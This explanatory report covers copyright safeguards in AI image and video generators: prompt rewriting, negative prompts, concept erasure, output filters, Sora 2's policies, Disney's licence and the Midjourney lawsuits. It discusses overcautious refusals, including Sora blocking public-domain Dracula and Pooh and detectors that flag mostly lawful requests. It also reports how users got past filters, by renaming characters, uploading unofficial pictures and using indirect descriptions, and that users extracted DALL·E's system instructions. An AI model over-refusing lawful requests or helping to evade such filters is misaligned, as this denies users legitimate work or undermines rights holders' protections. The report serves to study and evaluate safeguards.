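This limits the usefulness of removing duplicates from the training data. Earlier attempts to extract exact copies from Stable Diffusion succeeded most often with pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the data, so removing duplicates helps against exact copying. It does little to prevent images of Snoopy, because a thousand different pictures of him contain no duplicates. The same problem affects artworks. Midjourney drew close likenesses of Banksy's girl with a red balloon even when Sag left out the artist's name, because many slightly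 different pictures of that mural carry similar captions.

Sag suggests replacing characters' names in training captions with general descriptions, so that a model would learn about cartoon dogs in general from pictures of Snoopy. This might work for Snoopy, since the training data would include many other cartoon dogs. It would probably work less well for Mario. If every picture of him had a caption about a plumber in a video game, the model might link him even more strongly to "plumber" and "video game", which are already enough to produce him.

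### Rewriting the request and steering away from the name

He and colleagues tested two safeguards that a company can add without retraining its model. The first was prompt rewriting. To imitate OpenAI's method, they gave GPT-4 a version of the instructions that users had extracted from DALL·E's system. These told it to replace any protected character with a description of a specific different figure, with another colour, hairstyle or other visible trait.

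Rewriting prompts alone reduced the number of recognizable characters from about 30 to 14. GPT-4 often kept too much of the original. In the researchers' example, it removed Mario's name but kept his moustache, cap and overalls, so the prompt still described a disguised variant of him. The failed rewrites contained on average 0.67 of the five words that appear most often in captions with the character's name, compared with 0.39 for the successful ones.

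The second safeguard was a negative prompt, $n$, which replaces the blank caption in the guidance formula:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(x_t,c) - w\,\varepsilon(x_t,n)$$

If the user types "Mario" and the negative prompt is also "Mario", the two noise estimates are identical and the formula reduces to $\varepsilon(x_t,c)$. The negative prompt then cancels only the extra weight that guidance gives to the user's words, so the model still follows the prompt at normal strength and draws Mario. This probably explains why using the name as a negative prompt, without any other measure, reduced the count only from 30 to 24.

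After a rewrite, the prompt and the negative prompt differ, and the subtraction has something to remove. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A detector decides whether the request points to a known character, and which one.
2. A language model rewrites the request without the name.
3. The system puts the name, and the words most closely linked with it, into the negative prompt.
4. The image generator draws from the rewritten request while steering away from the negative prompt.

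The results for Playground, averaged over three runs, show how much the safeguards depend on each other. Lower counts and higher fit are better.

| Negative prompt | Original prompt: characters | Original prompt: fit | Rewritten prompt: characters | Rewritten prompt: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
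| The name and ten linked words | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The negative prompt "copyrighted character" had no effect, presumably because few captions mention copyright. Image generators learn what things look like but not who owns them, so the system has to specify which character to avoid.

The combination also worked on the other downloadable models, though less well for video.

| Model | Characters without safeguards | Characters with both safeguards |
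|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 |
| VideoFusion | 28.3 | 11.3 |

GPT-4V's mistakes make the smallest of these numbers uncertain, but they can't account for a fall from 30 to 4.

A bigger reservation is that in the main experiment the researchers supplied the right character for each negative prompt, whereas a real system would have to identify it. They tested a language model as a detector on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. It caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. Most real requests have nothing to do with famous characters, so wrong flags could outnumber correct ones. If one request in 100 leads to a famous character, then out of 10,000 requests the detector would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 330.

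If the system refused every flagged request, more than three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. Steering by mistake does much less harm, because a user who wants an ordinary beagle may never notice that it was drawn with "Snoopy" in the negative prompt. A company can therefore use a more sensitive detector if it steers instead of refusing.

### A cartoon mouse instead of Mickey Mouse

According to the CONS scores, users lose almost nothing. The score even rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with both safeguards, probably because the rewritten prompts described the wanted traits in more detail. But CONS only measures general traits, so a request for Mickey Mouse counts as satisfied when the user receives some other cartoon mouse.

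That is reasonable for someone who wanted a cheerful mouse and named the first one that came to mind, but it is not much use to a child who loves Mickey, a parodist, or a bakery with a Disney licence. The measure also has no way to credit a system for drawing the public-domain Mickey of 1928. GPT-4V would probably classify him as a copyrighted character.

The measure also favours a different kind of substitute from the one in Anthropic's rule against drawing known characters. The skateboarding axolotl that Claude offers in place of Sonic would score badly on CONS because it is not a hedgehog, while a new blue hedgehog would score well if GPT-4V did not recognize it as Sonic. A substitute like the hedgehog is closer to what users wanted but leaves a narrower margin of safety.

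Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, tried to widen the margin without changing the subject. Their system rewrites a request in several ways, draws a picture from each version with a negative prompt, and shows the user only the most ordinary result. It measures the distance $d$ between every pair of pictures and picks the one with the smallest average distance from the rest:

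$$y^* = \arg\min_{y_i}\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

Choosing the most typical picture fits copyright law quite well, because stock figures have little or no protection. Compared with rewriting and a negative prompt alone, the method more than halved the number of copyrighted characters when users named them, and almost eliminated them when users did not. However, it can fail if the model's typical output is already a protected character. If seven pictures out of ten show Mario, the method will choose a picture of Mario. The system also has to generate many pictures to deliver one, and by design it discards the unusual ones, which some users would have preferred.

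In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) of the reinsurance company Munich Re added plain instructions to the prompt. They used the same 50 characters but had people judge the pictures. Their most effective instruction asked for an original creation with new shapes, colours and clothing. On Stable Diffusion 2, it cut the rate of pictures judged infringing by 85%, even though the prompt still contained the character's name. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the rate by only 8%. The researchers suspect this is because larger models memorize characters more firmly. Combining the instruction with rewriting and negative prompts cut the rate by 98%.

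The judges still recognized Pikachu when he was disguised by a change of clothes or by some changes of colour, but they did not recognize Spider-Man in different clothes. Spider-Man's costume covers his whole body, whereas Pikachu's ears, cheeks and tail remain whatever he wears. Groot, the walking tree from Marvel's films, still appeared in the samples Sarna and colleagues displayed from one model, whichever method was used. These were the judgements of a few people in a study, not a court, but they fit the case law, in which the importance of a change depends on which feature it affects.

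### Removing a character from the model

Prompt rewriting and negative prompts only work while a company controls the system, because someone who downloads an image generator can leave them out. Researchers have therefore tried to remove characters from the trained model itself, which they call concept removal or concept erasure. In a common version, they train the model further until the word "Mario" no longer produces images of the character, while other prompts work as before.

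Indirect anchoring makes a character harder to remove from a model, because the model links the character to more than its name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) therefore trains with 20 sets of varied prompts about Mario instead of a single keyword. For two existing removal methods, this nearly halved a score of how much of Mario remained. The test used 1,000 pictures from prompts at five levels of complexity. Another 1,000 prompts checked that the model could still draw ten other characters, such as Batman and the Hulk.

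If the training removes too little, Mario returns when a user describes him, but if it removes too much, the model may lose the ability to draw moustaches or overalls. *Erase but Preserve* (2026) describes a method with an adjustable degree of removal. It replaces the numbers that represent the character's name with a learned substitute, which changes the character but keeps the general structure of the picture. The researchers report that the method can remove several characters at once and that the substitutes also work on other models.

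Much of this research covers only a few famous characters. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) tests removal on FLUX.1-Schnell, a fairly recent downloadable model, but with only five superheroes. *DyME* (2025) provides a list of about 300 character names for larger removal tests, which is still a small part of what studios, game companies and individual illustrators own.

Concept removal, like leaving a character out of the training data, affects every user, including staff who work for the character's owner. A company could keep a complete model for verified customers, but most downloadable models have no such arrangement. Removal may still be the best option for a model that strangers will run on their own computers, since the company can't intervene later.

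### Comparing the picture with the original

An output filter checks the picture rather than the prompt, so indirect anchoring does not get around it. Some filters use a general vision-language model to recognize characters, as He and colleagues did with GPT-4V. Such a model may miss a character that is obscure or newer than its training data. Other filters compare each picture with a collection of reference pictures, so an illustrator with a few hundred readers could have her hedgehog character protected by submitting a drawing of it.

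Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-Shield*, made this kind of comparison fast enough to run while the picture is still forming. Their filter first turns every reference picture into a list of numbers and stores the lists. It then uses the nearly straight route that rectified-flow models take from noise $\varepsilon$ to the finished picture $x$. At time $t$ the unfinished picture is $z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$. The network estimates the direction of travel, $v = x - \varepsilon$. Adding the remaining distance in that direction gives an estimate of the finished picture:

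$$\hat{x} = z_t + (1-t)\,v$$

The filter compares this estimate with all the stored references and stops generating the image if the closest match exceeds a threshold. With the image generator Z-Image-Turbo, it reached a decision after the first of nine steps, in about 0.45 seconds, while methods that waited for the finished image took more than two seconds. With Qwen-Image, it needed 25 of the 50 steps because the early estimates were too blurry.

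To measure accuracy, Taniguchi and colleagues calculated how often the filter gave a higher score to a picture that matched a reference than to one that didn't. A perfect filter would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. The filter got about 0.86 on Z-Image-Turbo and 0.84 on Qwen-Image, roughly as good as the best slower method. In separate tests on Z-Image-Turbo, it got 0.99 for characters and other protected designs in one dataset and 0.83 in another, but only 0.65 for artistic styles. The low result for styles matters little for US copyright, which doesn't protect them.

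These scores probably overstate how well the filter works, because the innocent pictures came from unrelated prompts. Telling Sonic from an unrelated picture is much easier than telling him from another fast hedgehog, and the hard legal cases mostly involve similar characters. The filter also can't distinguish protected versions of a character from unprotected ones. One of the researchers' examples of unwanted content uses a prompt for an old, black-and-white Mickey Mouse, which could be the public-domain design of 1928.

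*InGuard* (2026) includes look-alikes in its test of a different guardrail, but it treats them as harmless. The guardrail has to block Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. If it blocks a figure that shares visual features with Doraemon but is not Doraemon, the test counts that as a mistake. Anthropic's rule would count some of the same figures as disguised variants and treat blocking them as correct. A filter's error rate therefore depends on which look-alikes count as violations, so rates from different studies can't be compared directly.

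A filter can also revise pictures as well as block them. In *CopyJudge* (2025), a vision-language model scores how similar the generated picture is to a source picture. If the score is above a threshold, the system rewrites the prompt and draws again, repeating this until the score falls to the threshold. *AMCR* (2025) describes a related system that also checks for partial copying, where only some of the picture resembles a protected work. Because the repeated process stops as soon as a picture passes, the result may be a slightly altered copy. Setting the threshold well below the level of similarity that concerns the company's lawyers would reduce this risk, but the system would reject more drawings.

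Companies also have a legal reason to build such filters. Sag (2026) argues in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* that monitoring and filtering output will strengthen AI companies' fair use defences. He also expects filters to make licensing easier, as YouTube's Content ID did for video. Content ID compares uploads with files from rights owners, who can then block a match or take a share of its advertising revenue. A collection of reference characters could also support both blocking and licensing, since a system that recognizes Sonic can block images of him or charge for them.

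### What commercial systems did in 2026

Most of the experiments on safeguards used downloadable models, because researchers can change them. The broadest test of commercial systems comes from Sony, which owns film and game characters. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven commercial image generators and three downloadable ones in March 2026. The 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Some contained the name, and others only a description or keywords.

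The downloadable models refused nothing. Among the commercial ones, Stability AI's refused about 1% of prompts and Amazon's Titan Image G2 about half. Refusals were much more common when a prompt contained a name. The three strictest systems, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of those prompts. On average, the fourteen models refused only 7–8% of prompts without a name.

The models still produced something recognizable for 27–28% of the prompts without names, compared with about 50% of those with names. In the three strictest systems, name filters had reduced the rate for prompts with names to about the rate for prompts with only descriptions, but had not reduced either rate to zero.

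Hoag and colleagues also found that the filters let most logo prompts through. The three strictest systems refused at most 2% of them, compared with roughly 30–70% of prompts in the other categories. DALL·E 3, however, refused 24% of logo prompts, its highest rate for any category. Companies may worry more about film studios than about carmakers, or think that most pictures with a logo mislead nobody.

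The refusal figures are fairly reliable because they come from the systems' own error codes, although the codes don't show which safeguard caused a refusal. The figures for recognizable pictures are less reliable. On a separate set of labelled pictures, the detector was right only 67.7% of the time. Together with its other reported scores, this implies that it flagged nearly half of the pictures that people had labelled as not showing the intended character, person or logo, though some of these may have shown a different one. Earlier detectors also tended to flag characters that weren't there. Hoag and colleagues report that *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) found that seven older models generally caught more than 80% of protected characters, but that fewer than 60% of the pictures they flagged actually showed one. The comparison between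 prompts with and without names is more reliable than either rate alone, since the same detector judged both.

Researchers have paid less attention to lawful requests that filters refuse. *OVERT* (2025), a set of prompts for testing over-refusal in image generators, has a copyright category that includes uses for teaching and other fair purposes. One prompt asks for a visual guide to using well-known characters in classroom writing exercises. Running these prompts with the Sony test would show whether Amazon's stricter systems block only more copying or also more lawful requests.

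Some newer systems and uses remain largely untested. The Sony test did not include ChatGPT Images 2.5, and OpenAI's published results for that system do not cover copyright. Users can also upload a picture of a character and have a system animate it, in which case the wording of the prompt hardly matters. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes this method, and video in general, as relatively underexplored.

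None of these experiments covers drawing with code either. Negative prompts and early estimates of the finished picture depend on how image generators remove noise, so they have no direct equivalent when a language model writes SVG. Rewriting the request and comparing the rendered drawing with reference pictures would still be possible.

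## Sora 2 and the choice between blocking characters and licensing them

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 had three policies on famous characters in about ten weeks. At its release on 30 September 2025, users could make videos of many famous characters unless the owners had objected. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control, and on 11 December Disney announced a licence for more than 200 of its characters. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and the Disney deal ended too.

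### A launch with famous characters in it

Sora 2 generates short videos with sound from written descriptions, and OpenAI released it with an app for sharing them. Users quickly filled the app with characters they didn't own. One video, reproduced by MPR News (2025), shows SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) describes another that put Ronald McDonald in the dating show *Love Is Blind*. The headline of CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) comes from an AI-made Altman saying he hopes Nintendo doesn't sue. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told CNBC that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright.

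Some owners had a few days' warning. Babu (2025), in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had begun notifying studios and talent agencies the week before. Their characters would appear in Sora unless they opted out. Disney opted out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, so users could not make Spider-Man or Darth Vader. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* explains that OpenAI did not accept blanket opt-outs, so owners had to file a separate request for each character or video.

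OpenAI protected real people much more carefully than fictional characters. Users had to verify their identity before they could appear in a video, and they decided who else could use their likeness. They could also delete any video that featured them or make requests about how they appeared, such as always wearing a fedora, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). OpenAI also blocked music that imitated living artists or existing works. If a user asked for SpongeBob singing a current hit, Sora was supposed to withhold the song but could still show SpongeBob.

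Technical limits don't seem to explain why characters were left unprotected. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on both the prompt and the finished video. OpenAI tested these safeguards with thousands of prompts about sex, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. In each category, the safeguards blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos and let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless ones. OpenAI reported no test for fictional characters and did not mention copyright. Recognizing thousands of characters is harder than recognizing violence, but OpenAI was evidently able to block Disney's characters when Disney asked.

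### Opt-out and opt-in

Under an opt-out rule, a system may draw a character until the owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. The choice matters most for owners who do nothing. Sega would hear about a popular new video app within hours, but an illustrator with a few hundred readers might never hear of it, and under an opt-out rule her silence would count as consent.

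Copyright law normally requires permission first. Jason Bloom, a copyright lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025), called an opt-out arrangement unusual for that reason. CODA, a trade association that fights piracy of Japanese anime, games and books, told OpenAI in a written request on 27 October that Japanese law also normally requires permission first. It said a company that copies without permission can't escape liability by offering to stop when the owner complains.

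The closest US equivalent to an opt-out is the takedown procedure for websites that host users' uploads. Such a site can avoid damages if it meets certain conditions, which include removing infringing material promptly when the copyright owner reports it. OpenAI promised to honour takedown requests for Sora, but it is doubtful that this protection extends to videos made by a company's own model.

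Altman defended fan-made videos by writing that many owners were "very excited" about what he called interactive fan fiction and expected it to bring them value. Some owners tolerate fan art, and a company can't negotiate with every illustrator before a launch. But OpenAI had opposed opt-out rules for training data because of their "significant implementation challenges". Those rules would have made AI companies find and remove material, whereas Sora's rule left most of the work to the owners.

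The two rules also require different filters. Suppose a model can draw 1,000 characters that someone owns, the owners of 100 of them respond to the company, and the filter catches 90% of the characters it is supposed to block.

| | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| What the 100 owners do | Object | Agree |
| Characters the filter should block | 100 | 900 |
| Characters it misses | 10 | 90 |
| Characters that appear without permission | 910 | 90 |

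Switching to opt-in cuts the number of unauthorized characters by about 90%, but the filter now has to recognize nine times as many characters as before. Owners who object can send reference pictures, but nobody sends pictures of the 900 characters whose owners never replied, so the company has to work out for itself what they look like.

The characters that the filter misses will mostly be obscure ones, so opt-in gives the illustrator a better rule on paper than in practice.

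### A promise of finer control

In *Sora update #1* on 3 October, Altman promised owners "more granular control over generation of characters". The system would resemble the opt-in rule for real people, with additional controls. Owners could specify how users might use their characters, "including not at all", and those who allowed their characters to be used might receive a share of Sora's revenue. He warned that some videos that should be blocked would still get through.

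Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) describes this as a switch from opt-out to opt-in. Altman's wording was less definite, because he didn't say what Sora would do with a character whose owner never responded. More than three weeks later, CODA, relying on media reports, still called it an opt-out system.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents Disney, Netflix, Warner Bros. and other large studios, was not satisfied with a promise of control. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), the association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said on 6 October that preventing infringement remained OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'. His objection applies to any system that makes owners configure settings before a company stops copying their characters. It has less force against a true opt-in rule, which protects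 owners who do nothing, at least if the filter works.

Besides changes to OpenAI's filters, CODA wanted the company to stop training on its members' works without permission. It argued that copying works during training may infringe copyright when a model later reproduces specific works. This claim is less certain than the complaint about the videos, because Japanese law has a broad exception for machine learning. An output filter could not meet the training demand, since it only blocks what the model has already learned to draw.

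OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that the company had consulted owners before and after the launch. He also denied that the opt-out rule was a publicity stunt. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to attract media coverage. Chang may well be right that nobody planned the backlash, but OpenAI almost certainly knew that an opt-in rule was possible, because it had used one for people's faces since the first day.

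### What Sora refused after the change

OpenAI tightened the filters within days. Around the time of Altman's announcement, The Decoder noted that Sora was apparently blocking prompts that mentioned *South Park*. About a week after the launch, Sora refused a reporter's request for Dracula spending time in Paris, with a message that the content "may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content", according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. Sora also refused requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh.

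All three characters have versions in the US public domain. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897, and the first book about Winnie-the-Pooh, from 1926, has been free to use since 2022. However, Disney's later film version of Pooh is still under copyright, and Universal's 1931 film of *Dracula* remains so until the end of 2026.

The message's wording also sets a lower bar for refusal than the law sets for infringement, because a character can lawfully resemble a famous one, as Ralph Hinkley did. The message also didn't identify the third-party content, whereas Claude names the character it declines to draw. Without that information, the reporter couldn't tell whether Sora was blocking every Dracula or only one film's version, and so couldn't easily ask for a lawful alternative.

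Creative Bloq reported that some users got protected characters past the new filters by changing the names or uploading unofficial pictures. This suggests that the filters relied partly on the words in the prompt, an approach that He and colleagues' experiments had already shown to be inadequate. Sora therefore allowed some disguised versions of protected characters even though it refused a vampire that anyone may draw.

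OpenAI has said little about how these filters worked or how often they made mistakes. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published nearly six months after the launch, describes protections for likeness, music and minors in some detail but does not mention fictional characters.

### Disney's licence

In December, Disney moved from blocking its characters on Sora to licensing them. It announced a three-year agreement that would let users make short videos on Sora, and images in ChatGPT, with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The characters included Mickey Mouse, Ariel, Stitch, Iron Man, Darth Vader and Yoda, and the agreement also covered costumes, props, vehicles and famous settings. Disney planned to show a selection of the videos on its streaming service, Disney+.

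The licence covered "animated, masked and creature characters" but no actor's likeness or voice. Darth Vader was a simple case if he stayed masked and didn't speak in James Earl Jones's voice. Han Solo was harder because the licence allowed animated or illustrated versions of him but not Harrison Ford's face. Sora would have had to change the face or decline a request for a realistic Han Solo, even though he was on the list of licensed characters.

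The licence had unusual financial terms. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares on set terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI would pay for the characters entirely in warrants. Disney's gain would therefore have depended mainly on the value of OpenAI's shares rather than on how many people made videos with its characters.

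A licence makes some otherwise infringing pictures lawful. Matthew Sag, the law professor who named the Snoopy problem, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have a very strong case for training on unlicensed material. He thought their real difficulty was output, because a fair use defence starts to "crumble" when memorized characters appear in it. He also thought that a company with the right partners could train an image or video model entirely on licensed material. He considered this impossible for a language model, which would need about a billion deals.

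### From a refusal rule to a permission list

A licence adds a permission list to the refusal rule, and the system has to consult it before it decides:

1. It identifies every known character in the request or the finished video.
2. It looks up each one on the list of licensed characters.
3. It checks the conditions of the licence, such as the exclusion of actors' faces.
4. It delivers the video only if every character passes.

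Recognizing the characters in a request is still the first and hardest step, and a licence does little to make it easier. Suppose a user asks for Stitch racing a fast blue hedgehog. Disney's licence covers Stitch, but Sonic belongs to Sega. If the system fails to recognize Sonic because the user never typed his name, it will deliver a video in which only Stitch is licensed.

Disguised variants are much less of a problem for licensed characters. A Disney licence probably allows a green Stitch with a new name as an adaptation, and if the system mistakes an original alien for Stitch, it can still deliver the video. That licence doesn't cover Sonic, so a green hedgehog called Dash still needs Sega's permission, and a system that mistakes an original hedgehog for Sonic will refuse a lawful request. A system with a Disney licence therefore needs its filter mainly for characters Disney doesn't own,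 and Disney's reference pictures don't help it recognise those.

Licensing also favours large owners. Disney could offer 200 famous characters in one negotiation, but for the illustrator with one hedgehog character, the lawyers might cost more than the licence would earn. Altman's plan to share revenue could have reached more owners if OpenAI had let them sign up on standard terms, as YouTube does with advertising. Someone would still have had to check that they owned the characters.

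A licence to make videos also doesn't permit every later use of them. Disney described videos that fans would watch and share, but did not mention selling T-shirts or party banners. A parent could probably have shown a Stitch video at a birthday party, but a market trader who printed pictures from it would have needed a separate licence.

### Disney's letters to Google and ByteDance

In the same week as the OpenAI deal, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging widespread infringement of its characters across Google's AI products, according to Axios' *Disney's landmark OpenAI deal comes as AI battle rages* (2025). These products include Gemini, an assistant that can make pictures. Disney said that it had raised the problem months earlier and that Google had done nothing. In a reply reported in VCPost's *Disney Files a Cease-and-Desist Against Google Over AI Copyright* (2025),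 Google said it had a "mutually beneficial relationship" with Disney and would keep talking to the company, but did not commit to any particular change in Gemini.

The licence gave Disney a better argument against Google, because the market harm that counts against fair use can include lost licence fees. Before December, Google could have argued that nobody paid for the right to generate pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the deal let Disney point to a buyer. The argument would have been stronger still if OpenAI had paid in cash, since it is hard to say how much of the warrants was for Mickey and how much was for Disney's investment.

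ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, faced similar complaints in February 2026 over its video generator Seedance 2.0. Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter as well, and ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards. It is hard to tell how much they improved. Sony's test of commercial systems the following month covered only image generators, so it doesn't show whether Seedance now blocks famous characters, let alone renamed ones.

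Disney and other studios had already sued the image generator Midjourney and the video company MiniMax. Neither dispute began with an offer like the one Disney made to OpenAI. A studio can sue and license at the same time, and the threat of a lawsuit probably makes a licence more attractive.

### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed this largely to Sora's heavy use of computing power, which every leading AI company was short of. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI also wanted fewer products. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April and scheduled outside developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

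When the companies announced the Disney agreement, it still depended on final contracts and board approval. They expected the characters to arrive in early 2026, but it is unclear whether users ever got them. The licence therefore provides little evidence about how well a permission list works in practice or whether fans would have kept within its limits.

In *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service*, CODA called the closure a milestone in its own efforts. CODA's complaints may have added to the cost of running Sora, but OpenAI's reported reasons were unrelated to copyright. CODA warned that other companies' video generators carry the same risks, and it planned to investigate them for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

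Disney said in a statement quoted by BusinessDay that it had learned from working with OpenAI and would keep looking for AI partners. In November 2026 it announced that it would work with Adobe on image and video models tailored to Disney's properties, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*. The companies call the models "artist-led", which suggests that they are mainly for professionals rather than the fans who would have used Sora. If so, Disney can decide who uses the models, and its artists won't need a filter that blocks characters such as Mickey Mouse.

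## Hollywood's lawsuits over character images: Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an image generator, six months before Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI. In September 2025, Warner Bros. also sued Midjourney, and all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Midjourney argues, among other things, that its users are responsible for the pictures they request. If the courts agree, an AI company could ignore many complaints about characters at little legal risk, but if they don't, the company itself may be infringing copyright each time it delivers a picture of Darth Vader.

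### The studios' evidence

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) contains 31 comparisons between Midjourney's pictures and the studios' own versions of the characters. Most of the prompts include the character's name, as in "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", and many include the word "screencap", meaning a still from a film or programme. Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) makes similar comparisons for Batman, Bugs Bunny, Scooby-Doo and others.

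The Center for Art Law points out that this strategy suits pictures, because a court can compare them side by side without settling the harder questions about training. The studios chose clear cases and included no prompts for a changed character, such as a purple Yoda in a business suit. A victory on these pictures would therefore leave open how different a disguised variant has to be to avoid infringement.

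Some prompts name no character at all:

| Prompt | Characters in Midjourney's pictures |
|---|---|
| "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man |
| "classic comic book superhero battle" | Superman, Batman and the Flash |
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | The Minions |
| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* |
| "man in robes with light sword, movie screen cap" | Luke Skywalker |
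| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa |

The last four come from tests that the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published in January 2024. All six are examples of indirect anchoring, which He and colleagues measured on other image generators. The studios list only prompts that worked, so their examples don't show how often such prompts work. Sony's test of fourteen models is a better guide to the frequency.

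The prompts also differ in how strongly they point to an existing work. A user who types "screencap" is asking for a still from some film, even without naming it. A user who types "Superhero fight scene" may well want new heroes, but gets Spider-Man.

### Filters for nudity but not for Darth Vader

Midjourney already refuses requests for nudity or violence, telling the subscriber that the "AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt". The company's published standards also rule out hate speech, misleading pictures of public figures and culturally insensitive imagery, but don't mention copyrighted characters.

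Disney and Universal asked Midjourney for similar filters before they sued. They say Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing Disney's letter, but never replied to Universal. In April 2025, Midjourney released a new version of its image generator that still drew the studios' characters.

Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that when Midjourney launched its video generator in June 2025, the system blocked users from animating many images of Warner's characters that Midjourney itself had generated. Warner says the company removed this block in August and promised subscribers "fewer blocked jobs". It cites this as proof that Midjourney could recognize the characters and knew it was copying them.

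The episode shows more clearly that Midjourney could block such requests than why it stopped blocking them. A company may loosen a filter because it refuses too many lawful requests, as Anthropic did with its rule on games. But Anthropic still refused plain requests for copies, whereas Midjourney, according to Warner, went on to animate Superman.

Warner lists three measures that other AI companies use: leaving characters out of the training data, rejecting prompts that ask for them, and screening the finished pictures. Rejecting such prompts would not have stopped "Superhero fight scene", which names no character, so the studios' evidence suggests that Midjourney would also have to screen its pictures.

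Disney and Universal want the court to bar Midjourney from offering its service without "appropriate copyright protection measures". They don't specify how well these measures would have to work, so a judge who granted the order would have to decide, for example, whether a filter that caught nine out of ten images of Minions was good enough.

### Direct and secondary claims

The studios mainly claim that Midjourney infringed their copyrights directly, by copying their works for training and by copying their characters in the pictures it generates. They also claim secondary liability in case the court decides that subscribers are the "volitional actors", meaning the people whose choices cause the copying.

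| Claim over a picture | Who makes the copy | What the studios must prove about Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney | Its own conduct caused the copying, whether or not it knew or intended this |
| Vicarious liability | The subscriber | It could supervise subscribers and profited directly from their infringement |
| Contributory liability | The subscriber | It intended subscribers to infringe |

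Knowledge still affects the damages for direct infringement, because a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Midjourney's cheapest plan costs $10 a month for about 200 pictures, or about five cents each, so the maximum award for a single film equals the price of about three million pictures.

For vicarious liability, the studios have good evidence that Midjourney can supervise its users. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* cites Midjourney's existing filters and its terms of service, which let the company block prompts automatically and close the accounts of repeat infringers.

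Direct profit is harder to prove. The internet provider in *Cox v. Sony* charged a flat fee, while Midjourney's plans range from $10 to $120 a month, with more processing time at higher prices. Someone who makes hundreds of pictures of Yoda may pay more, but pictures of a teapot would take about as much processing time. The studios therefore need to show that their characters attract subscribers.

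Some of the studios' evidence for this is weak. They cite Reddit posts, including one of Darth Vader with 116 votes and one of a stormtrooper with 22, although Midjourney had nearly 21 million users. Midjourney's public gallery, the Explore page, is better evidence. The studios ran 32 searches there for characters and films and found pictures of their characters each time. This shows that subscribers like making these pictures, but not that they would cancel if Midjourney stopped them.

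### Midjourney's defence

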